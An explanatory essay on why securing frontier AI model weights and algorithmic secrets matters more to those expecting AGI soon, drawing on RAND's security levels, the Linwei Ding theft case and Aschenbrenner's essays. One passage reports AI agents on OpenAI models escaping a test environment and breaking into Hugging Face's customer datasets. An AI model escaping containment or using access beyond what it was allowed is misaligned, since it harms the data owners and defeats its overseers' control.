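# Why the security of frontier AI model weights ranks higher for those who expect AGI soon

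## What can be stolen from an AI company, and why its value depends on the forecast

A company that trains a leading AI model produces a file of numbers. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computer chips can run the model without the company's consent. Since about 2024, researchers, companies and legislators, mostly in the United States, have argued over how much effort the country should put into preventing such a theft. Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts about AI. People who expect AI to match human ability in most intellectual work within a few years tend to rank protecting these files near the top of national policy. Others expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and they tend to think that losing any one model would change little.

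### Model weights and what a thief can do with them

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them, and outputs a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. They number in the billions, according to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

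At two bytes each, a common format, one trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. By contrast, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, training a state-of-the-art model takes months of engineering, large curated datasets and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and the weights hold all of this in "compact, executable form". The company also cannot lock the file away, because to earn money from the model it has to put copies on many machines, some of them rented chips in shared data centres, and leave them there unchanged through millions of requests.

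Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, give a fair picture of what a thief would gain from stealing a closed model. People who have the weights can copy, modify, host and redistribute the model, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains, and the developer can neither watch what they do nor take the model back. When Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned their accounts. CBS News points out that it could do so because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. Anthropic could not do the same to a thief running a private copy, who would not need an account. The model's own refusals would not hold for long either. Many safeguards are in the weights themselves, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and *The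 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such safeguards as relatively easy to remove once the weights are out.

But the file is useless without hardware. While a model runs, its weights must be in the memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them just to hold its weights. One running copy can handle many requests at a time, but a thief who wants the equivalent of a large research staff needs many such groups of chips, and enough electricity and cooling to run them. The thief also needs the code that runs the model's calculations in the right order, and engineers who can divide the work among machines. *CloakLM* calls the marginal cost of reusing stolen weights "negligible", which is fair only by comparison with the cost of training.

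The cost of running AI models seems to matter to criminals. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that the security firm Symantec caught. The tool searches the internet for unprotected AI models and uses them to plan its break-ins while their owners pay for the computing. These thieves steal access to the models but not the weights, so an owner who notices can shut them out. Stolen weights are worth most to someone who already has large data centres, which in practice means a state or a big company.

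### Algorithmic secrets and distillation

A rival can also benefit from a company's algorithmic secrets without taking the weights. These are unpublished methods and know-how for building better models, such as how to select and clean the training data, how to keep a long training run from failing, and which design changes make a model more capable on the same chips. RAND, an American policy research organisation, calls them "algorithmic insights". Some fit in a few sentences, and an engineer who changes employer takes them along. A thief who steals the weights can use today's model at once but may learn little about how to build its successor. Stolen methods can be applied to every later model, though the thief must still pay for training before having a model to run.

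Such knowledge is also hard to protect, because people need it to do their jobs. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a rival can win without stealing a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time) if it can read the messages, meeting notes and project plans about the work. The writers are building a secure communications platform for sale, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but people do share sensitive know-how through ordinary office software.

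Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a rival's model many questions, often through accounts that hide who is asking, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer needs continued access to the service, but does not need to break in or obtain the weights. The result is a different model with some of the original's abilities. In September 2026 three US security agencies warned that six China-based firms had done this to American models on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, which limits what weight security can achieve regardless of when AGI is expected.

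### Two forecasts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Definitions differ, so a predicted date means little without one. A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI will arrive, and someone with short timelines expects it within a few years. Gradual diffusion is the view that AI's effects will arrive over decades, at the pace organisations adopt it. Someone can hold both views, since very capable models could exist soon and still take decades to change how hospitals and ministries work.

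The evidence has not settled how fast AI will advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes three courses up to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or plateau, for instance because of a shortage of data or energy. It could continue at its recent rate, or it could accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

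The short-timelines case for security rests largely on that last possibility. Suppose one developer has a nine-month lead, so its nearest follower needs nine months to reach what the leader can do now, and the leader's newest model makes AI research three times as fast (an R&D multiplier of three). In the next nine months the leader does research that would have taken 27 months at the old pace, while the follower does nine months' worth, so the gap widens by 18 months of work. If the follower steals the model on the first day, and has comparable chips and staff, the gap closes and stays closed. On this view, a few models become strategic assets within years, as a few weapons programmes once did, and one theft can decide the contest. *AI Security Priorities* refers to adversaries erasing "potentially years of technological advantage". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives'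 select committee on China, wrote to five AI companies at the end of September 2026 that the theft of an advanced model's weights could wipe out the American lead in one click. Alper reported the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The argument's weak point is its assumptions. If the R&D multiplier is close to one, or the thief is short of chips, most of the 18-month benefit of the theft disappears.

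To those who expect gradual diffusion, the same nine months are worth less. The theft gives the follower a model that it would have matched on its own by the end of that time, and the leader has meanwhile released a better one. Few organisations rebuild their work around a new tool in nine months, so the thief has little time to turn the model into economic or military strength. On this view, it matters more whose models firms and governments adopt, and a model can be widely adopted without any theft. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raises a similar concern. It found Chinese open-weight models already in wide use across the American economy because of their cost, adaptability and near-frontier performance. The chairmen compare this with the spread of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, through American networks because it was affordable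 and worked. The report is about dependence on Chinese technology, but it also recommends penalties for illicit extraction from American models.

Part of the case for guarding weights concerns terrorists rather than competition between countries. A terrorist group doesn't need to catch up with anyone; it needs only one capable model without safeguards. Khanna also warned in his letters that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The forecast still matters, because it affects how long protection would help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models lag the frontier by six months to a year. If that lag persists and developers keep publishing weights, securing a closed model delays the spread of its abilities by about that long. Someone who expects extreme danger within the next year will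 spend heavily on that delay, while someone who expects slower change will prefer to spend the money on resilience, meaning preparing society for abilities that many people will soon have.

### The public record of theft

As of December 2025, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights, according to a box on weight security in the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues add there that security varies across companies, and they mention an email breach at Microsoft, which shows that large technology firms do lose data to intruders.

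The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that model weights are safe. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Alper wrote in the autumn of 2026 that few cases of stolen weights were known, which is looser than Bengio and colleagues' "no confirmed" theft. Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for an account of their defences. He is a senior member of the responsible committee, and the fact that he had to ask suggests that the companies had disclosed little.

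Two incidents in 2026 came close to weight theft, but no one has reported that weights were stolen in either. In April, a group of outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems. The group could use the model but did not get a copy of it. Still, a small leak of know-how from one supplier had helped them get in through another.

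In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models and data, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI later promised measures including tighter controls over its own weights.

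### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was of designs for the machinery that trains and runs models, not of weights or, strictly, training methods. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's January 2026 announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that link its machines, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Such designs do not go out of date with the next model, but they are useful only to someone who can spend heavily on building.

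Ding had such plans. While still working at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of the company's documents, which cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look like he was at the office. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

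In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, the first convictions for AI-related economic espionage, according to the FBI. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage verdicts but let the trade-secret verdicts stand. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria ruled that the evidence for this was insufficient, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, this insider had spent about a year moving files out of one of the world's best-resourced technology companies.

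On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for the seriousness of the conduct, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms, including the start-up investor MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denied ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the Justice Department is appealing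 the dismissal of the espionage counts and Ding is appealing his conviction.

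## What RAND says it takes to protect weights and algorithmic secrets

Ding was one employee with a personal cloud account. An intelligence service can assign hundreds of specialists to the same target for a year or more, and measures that would have caught Ding might not slow them down. RAND has tried to work out what a company would need to defend against each kind of attacker, first for model weights in May 2024 and then for algorithmic secrets in July 2026. RAND does not decide in either report how much protection a given model or secret deserves.

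### How RAND drew up its list of attacks

For the first report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were information security specialists from the national security side of government, and the rest included security experts from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The lead author, Sella Nevo, and five colleagues also reviewed academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage.

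From all this, RAND compiled 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, which it calls attack vectors. It included an attack if it found evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

RAND's 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login details, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, in which RAND includes distillation. The other four are eavesdropping and other unusual routes into data or networks; physical entry, up to a military takeover; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. A company has to deal with all nine, because strength in one does not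 make up for weakness in another. For example, an attacker could steal a forgotten second copy of the weights from a poorly protected machine, however well the company guards the first.

RAND then asked the experts to rate, from one to five, how feasible each attack was for attackers of different strength. It told them to assume a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. The published scores are RAND's estimates of the experts' central view, not calculated averages. RAND rated eight of the attacks as probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

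The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and outsiders cannot check most claims about the strongest. Citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral, RAND counts one known leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, but these cases are weak evidence of what a state could do. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND reasonably concludes that counting known attacks would underestimate the danger, but this also means that the case for the most expensive defences depends heavily on testimony.

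### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each capacity has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably withstand an OC3 operation. Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table condenses the definitions reprinted in the second of the two reports, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

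| Level | Attacker, and resources for one operation | Typical measures for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, encryption in transit, external security reviews |
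| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders: ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Tightly restricted access, software interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
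| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing, in the SL4 row, keeps the weights encrypted in memory and processes them only inside a protected area of the chip, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

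Ding belongs in OC3, where RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though an insider has much less money and much more access than a syndicate. The SL2 measures are not designed to address insiders at all, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

Forecasts about AI matter most in deciding whether to move from SL4 to SL5. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable countries can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, but that even the most capable states mount only a handful of OC5 operations. A company therefore needs SL5 only if its model would be among some state's few most important targets. Someone who expects AGI within three years will think that likely, while someone who sees the model as a commercial product that rivals will match within months will probably find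 SL3 or SL4 sufficient.

Even SL5 is not a guarantee. RAND defines the lower levels by what a system "can likely thwart", but SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most OC5 operations. The experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable.

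### What companies could do soon, and what would take years

RAND lists urgent measures for AI companies and thinks a company that prioritised them could carry out most of them within about a year. The company would gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, and harden the interfaces through which people use the model. It would also set up a programme against insider threats and hire outside specialists to attack its systems as a real intruder would. These measures overlap heavily with SL3, and frontier companies had not fully implemented them in 2024.

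RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, which means protection against the most capable attackers, for a model that interacts with the internet. Doing so would take hardware that holds the weights and returns only the model's answers, physical limits on the flow of data out, and completely isolated networks for training and research. Developing and installing these measures might take five years, and companies would probably need help from the national security community. RAND was also unsure that anyone would start without being pushed.

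"If AI systems rapidly become more capable over the next few years", RAND writes, sufficient security will require companies to start investing at once, and to invest far more than they seem likely to by default. A five-year schedule starting in May 2024 ends in 2029. A government that expects AGI in 2027 is therefore already late, while one that expects it in the 2040s can wait to see whether models become dangerous enough to justify the expense. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects AGI in 2027, drew on the report in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. RAND takes no side, and notes a lively debate about how far different models need securing, "if at all".

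Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, has since argued for developing the ability to reach SL5 "if it becomes strategically important to do so". He points to the growing dependence of key national industries on AI. Someone who expects gradual diffusion could also accept this as a reason for security, but it is a weaker reason to hurry, because a country becomes dependent on AI only as fast as its organisations adopt it.

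Some of the work may take less time than RAND thought in 2024. RAND's later study *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that a developer could already use proven technology to build very secure sites for running finished models. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the study recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves millions of customers and changes its models every few months could hardly work within those limits.

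One assumption behind RAND's 2024 report now looks weaker. RAND expected frontier models to take up terabytes and keep growing, which would make theft easier to notice or prevent. In experiments on fairly small models, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026) found that a thief could compress the weights much further than developers normally do and still recover most of the model's abilities.

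### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The 2026 report covers algorithmic secrets of all kinds, including ways to improve a model after training or run it more cheaply. To show what such knowledge is worth, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate of progress in language models from 2012 to 2023. In that period, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If reaching that level took C units of computing at the start, then with the methods available t months later it took

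C × 2^(−t/8)

units. After one year this is about 35 per cent of C, which RAND rounds to a threefold yearly gain, and after two years it is an eighth. For a leader whose methods are nine months ahead, as in the example in the previous section, the formula gives a factor of about 2.2. A follower who stole all of those methods could train an equally good model with less than half the computing it would otherwise need. That would matter most to a developer who has good engineers but cannot get enough chips.

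The figure probably overstates what secrecy can protect, because it covers all progress in methods, including published ones such as the transformer, the basic design of today's language models. It is also an average over more than a decade, so it does not measure what any one technique is worth to a company. RAND adds that secrets stay valuable for only a limited time. Rivals may discover the same technique independently or make it obsolete, for some innovations within weeks.

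The method used to produce a model is harder to guard than the model's weights because it is in many places. A company can keep the weights on a few servers and let most employees use the model without being able to read the weights. The method is in source code, design documents, chat messages and presentation slides, and in the heads of everyone who works with it. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of AI companies, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology.

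A valuable algorithmic secret can be simple enough to pass on in conversation, unlike a trillion weights. RAND finds no strong connection between a secret's value and its complexity. Participants in its workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the central component of the transformer, could leak in an overheard phone call or a casual conversation at a party.

RAND held the workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, half of them remotely and in their own time, and the researchers interviewed eight experts in more depth. The researchers kept 38 attack vectors from the earlier framework, adapting some, and added six, for a total of 44 in the same nine categories. Most of the additions involve people: former employees, outsiders who draw information out of staff in conversation, someone looking over a researcher's shoulder, and surveillance from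 inside or outside the building. The experts rated human intelligence as the most serious threat. They also thought even amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, because these rely on company mistakes, such as exposed passwords, and need little skill.

### Dividing up what people know

To protect algorithmic secrets, RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, dividing information so that each person sees only the part their work requires. The second report has its own five levels, ISL1 to ISL5 (for "insight security level"), which match the same five kinds of attacker and add to the measures for weights. A company could reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thought spies were mainly after the weights.

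ISL1 is mostly ordinary computer security. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the company defines compartments, lists who belongs to each, labels documents by sensitivity and bans personal devices from AI research. RAND thinks companies could probably start on all of this now, although staff would begin to notice the restrictions at ISL3.

The last two levels would change what it is like to work at an AI company. At ISL4, encryption and the operating system separate the compartments, so that even a privileged user in one cannot open files in another. Staff must report relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel, and the company shields rooms to keep radio signals from escaping. At ISL5, nobody who works in one of the top compartments may work in another, all work on the protected methods takes place at approved sites, and some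 staff might live there. The purpose is to keep a spy who gets hired into one compartment from learning how the company builds its models.

This makes AI research harder, because people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and RAND acknowledges the difficulty. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, went further, saying that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount, and that government security clearances take too long for them. Her objection is strongest if timelines are short, because a company that slows its own research gives up some of the lead it is trying to protect.

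The workshop was not well placed to estimate that cost. Eleven of the participants' listed areas of expertise were in security engineering, security leadership or human-intelligence attacks, and only one was in AI research. RAND reports that its experts generally agreed that strict measures were necessary and costly, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost in a particular company. Experts from the intelligence community mostly thought physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

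Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which secrets merit protection. They think the answer depends on the particular secret and adversary and on the broader trajectory of AI development, and "these are judgments that we do not attempt to make". They also consider it an open question whether society gains or loses when general improvements in AI spread. They advise companies that might need ISL3 or higher within several years to start early on secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, since none of these can be arranged quickly. A company that is unsure about timelines can follow this advice without committing to ISL5, but it still has to pay for preparations it may never need.

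### Where the companies stand

Companies do not publicly state which RAND security level they have reached, and the levels that some promise in their policies do not show what they have achieved. The available estimates come from outsiders. Thiergart is one of the better placed to judge, because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry who work on protection against the most capable states. In her talk, on a page dated 30 May 2025, she estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might have begun on SL4, and that some were at a much lower level.

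About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the security of frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, which would mean protection against criminals and insiders but not against states. Together, the two estimates are weak evidence of slow improvement, because different people made them and neither rests on a published test. RAND describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so two competent assessors could grade the same company differently.

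The Task Force has begun to write a more exact standard for the top level. The first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in May 2026 and adds to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. According to the introduction, reproduced by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, this is version 0.1 and is expected to change significantly. Some of the requirements only approximate what governments can do, and the text marks where government involvement may ultimately be necessary.

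According to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the Task Force wants to make it more likely that frontier companies are protected against nation-state attacks by 2028. In May 2025, Thiergart thought AGI might be less than two years away, which is before that date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* similarly warns that, on the default path, companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research. If so, companies will be running their most valuable models behind defences that a determined state can breach. If AGI is instead fifteen years away, the same programme could run several years late and still finish in time.

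## "Situational Awareness": the argument that security must come before AGI

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays of about 165 pages that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, makes one of the most widely read cases for starting early. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on ways to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him that April over an alleged leak, which he denies. He says he fell out of favour after sending the board a memo that warned of Chinese industrial espionage and called OpenAI's security inadequate, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Tähtisijoittaja Leopold Aschenbrenner loi menestyvän AGI-rahaston* (2026), a profile on a Finnish investment site. He has had a financial stake in rapid AI progress since September 2024, when he opened a hedge fund named after the essays.

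"Situational Awareness" bases its argument for securing model weights on the claim that AGI could plausibly arrive by about 2027. If someone then stole a model that could automate AI research, they could use it to rapidly accelerate their own AI research. Building defences that can stop a state takes years, so the work has to start before the weights are worth stealing.

Writing in 2024, Aschenbrenner concedes in the security chapter of Situational Awareness that securing weights "doesn't matter that much right now", because GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would do little for China without the methods behind it. His case for protecting weights therefore doesn't depend on past thefts having done damage, but it rests almost entirely on a forecast.

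### The forecast, and what has become of the objections to it

Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he arrives at 2027 as the date for AGI by extending trends. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing by a factor of roughly three a year, and better methods contributed another factor of about three. Together they multiply "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better methods, by about ten each year, or 10,000 over the four years after GPT-4's release in 2023. He allows for larger computer clusters and puts his best guess at about 100,000, which is similar to the growth between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.

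He adds gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing practical limits on already capable models, for example by letting them use a computer or work on one problem for weeks. He admits that the error bars are large. Developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall if they found no way around this.

In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Trent Kannegieter complained that much more definite headline claims obscured such caveats. He thought the forecast relied on several leaps of faith, most importantly that language models can reason. He pointed out that models trained on "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A", and that GPT-4 never got more than 10 per cent of arithmetic answers right once the numbers reached five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles without language, the best model had scored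 43 per cent by July 2024, while people averaged 84.

Later models seem to have largely answered this objection. In November 2026, Zvi reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the report is right, the model cannot have found the answer in its training data, though it worked with a human expert.

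Kannegieter also expected data to run short. He cited a median estimate that high-quality public text could run out in 2028 and noted that much human expertise has never been written down. Developers have found at least a partial way around the problem in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In his 2025 essay on security, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, treats this as part of the standard recipe at leading companies (Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*). But the method needs a way to tell success from failure, and Kannegieter observed that most tasks have no clear win or loss, as Go does. This remains a reason to doubt that progress in mathematics and code will carry over to every job.

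He thought invented facts would be another obstacle, since a research system that fabricated results even occasionally would soon compound its errors. AI companies have used models for research anyway. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI help with research. The figures come from 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a Tencent report on a letter that Aschenbrenner sent to his investors on November 24. The speed-up is far greater than Kannegieter's article would suggest, but still well short of a system that does all of a researcher's work.

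It is therefore still unclear whether Aschenbrenner's date is right. In the letter he predicted that 2027 would bring three years' worth of progress and that Claude would be doing 95 per cent of Anthropic's research by that November, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*. He also forecast superintelligence in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026), which reports that the fund had lost 65 per cent in the third quarter. The loss is weak evidence against the forecast, since an investor can be right about a technology and wrong about share prices. His financial stake in the outcome is a better reason for caution, because Anthropic is the fund's largest holding in an unlisted company.

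People without his investments have also moved towards short timelines. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but they might not.

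Kannegieter's policy argument has held up better than the rest of his article. He feared that leaders who expected a decisive moment in three years could justify almost anything, including nationalising AI companies, shutting out foreign researchers and banning some large models. Another ten years would leave time for safety research and building trust between governments. This is a good argument against drastic and irreversible measures, but a weaker one against security engineering, which would still be useful if AGI came late. Kannegieter says that a delay gives policymakers time to prepare more effectively, and he does not argue for leaving weights exposed.

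### A stolen researcher

Aschenbrenner worries most about a theft that takes place just as AI systems begin to improve their successors without much human help. He thinks millions of automated researchers could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. A country that stole such a model could put its own copies to work on the same research, even if it had been far behind, and the United States would lose whatever lead it had. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon have been out of date, but copies of this model could build its replacement.

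Aschenbrenner's claim that China could do this "immediately" is too strong unless China also has the chips. He expects that it will. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he estimates that Chinese AI chips already cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also calls the number of these chips China can make a critical open question. A year later, Brundage attributed much of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's lag behind American companies to a shortage of computing power. A thief with a third of the leader's chips can run about a third as many copies of the stolen AI researcher, so it would start its own acceleration but probably not catch up at once.

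Aschenbrenner also argues that security would matter even if the United States stayed ahead, because he expects Russia, Iran and North Korea to attempt theft as well as China. He compares this with nuclear weapons, which governments try to keep from hostile states even when those states could never match the American arsenal.

### Why he wants to start before there is anything to steal

Protection against state attackers needs new hardware and a different cluster design, and Aschenbrenner thinks it also needs repeated rounds of building, testing and repair. He says only that this would take "many" years. RAND's estimate of about five years to reach SL5 supports him. He adds that Google DeepMind, which he considered perhaps the best protected AI company, had rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4.

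In his account, if the defences are late, the leading company must either go ahead and in effect hand superintelligence to China, or stop until the security work is finished and risk losing its lead. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on the companies' safety plans, makes much the same argument. It agrees that strong security is not needed yet, but warns that a company cannot simply start operating at SL5 on the day it becomes necessary.

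This part of the argument needs less confidence in 2027 than Aschenbrenner has. Let p be the probability that a model worth a state's greatest effort arrives before defences begun later would be ready. Let H be the harm that an early start would then prevent, and C the extra cost of starting now. Starting now is worthwhile if

p × H > C

Someone who gives AGI by 2027 only a one-in-ten chance should still start if the harm would be more than ten times the cost. Most of Kannegieter's objections are reasons to assign a lower probability. Those who expect gradual diffusion can accept a fairly high probability and still reject the conclusion, because they think the harm would be small for any single model.

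"Situational Awareness" proposes introducing the security measures in stages. It argued in 2024 that China's government did not yet take AGI seriously enough to make its greatest effort, so American companies "only" had to stay ahead of the espionage they actually faced. They could begin with the practices of secretive hedge funds and tighten them as foreign interest grew. This makes the proposal cheaper in its early years, but it depends on noticing when a foreign intelligence service changes its priorities, a change the service will try to hide.

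Leopold Aschenbrenner doubts that companies could secure AGI weights alone. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, even after a crash programme by the companies, and that getting the probability below 10% would take something like a government project. This is one person's estimate, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about the same question.

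### Why he puts secrets before weights

Aschenbrenner wanted algorithmic secrets protected years before weights were protected equally well, because the secrets would become valuable sooner. An AGI's weights do not exist until someone trains it, but he believed that companies were already inventing the methods they would use to train it, and he expected the most important ones to leak within 12 to 24 months.

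He values them at 10 to 100 times more computing power. The calculation uses the trend from his forecast. If better methods multiply effective compute by √10 each year, a lead of D years in methods is worth a factor of

10^(D/2)

A tenfold advantage therefore corresponds to a lead of two years, and a hundredfold advantage to four. For comparison, he estimates that American chip export controls perhaps triple what Chinese developers pay for computing.

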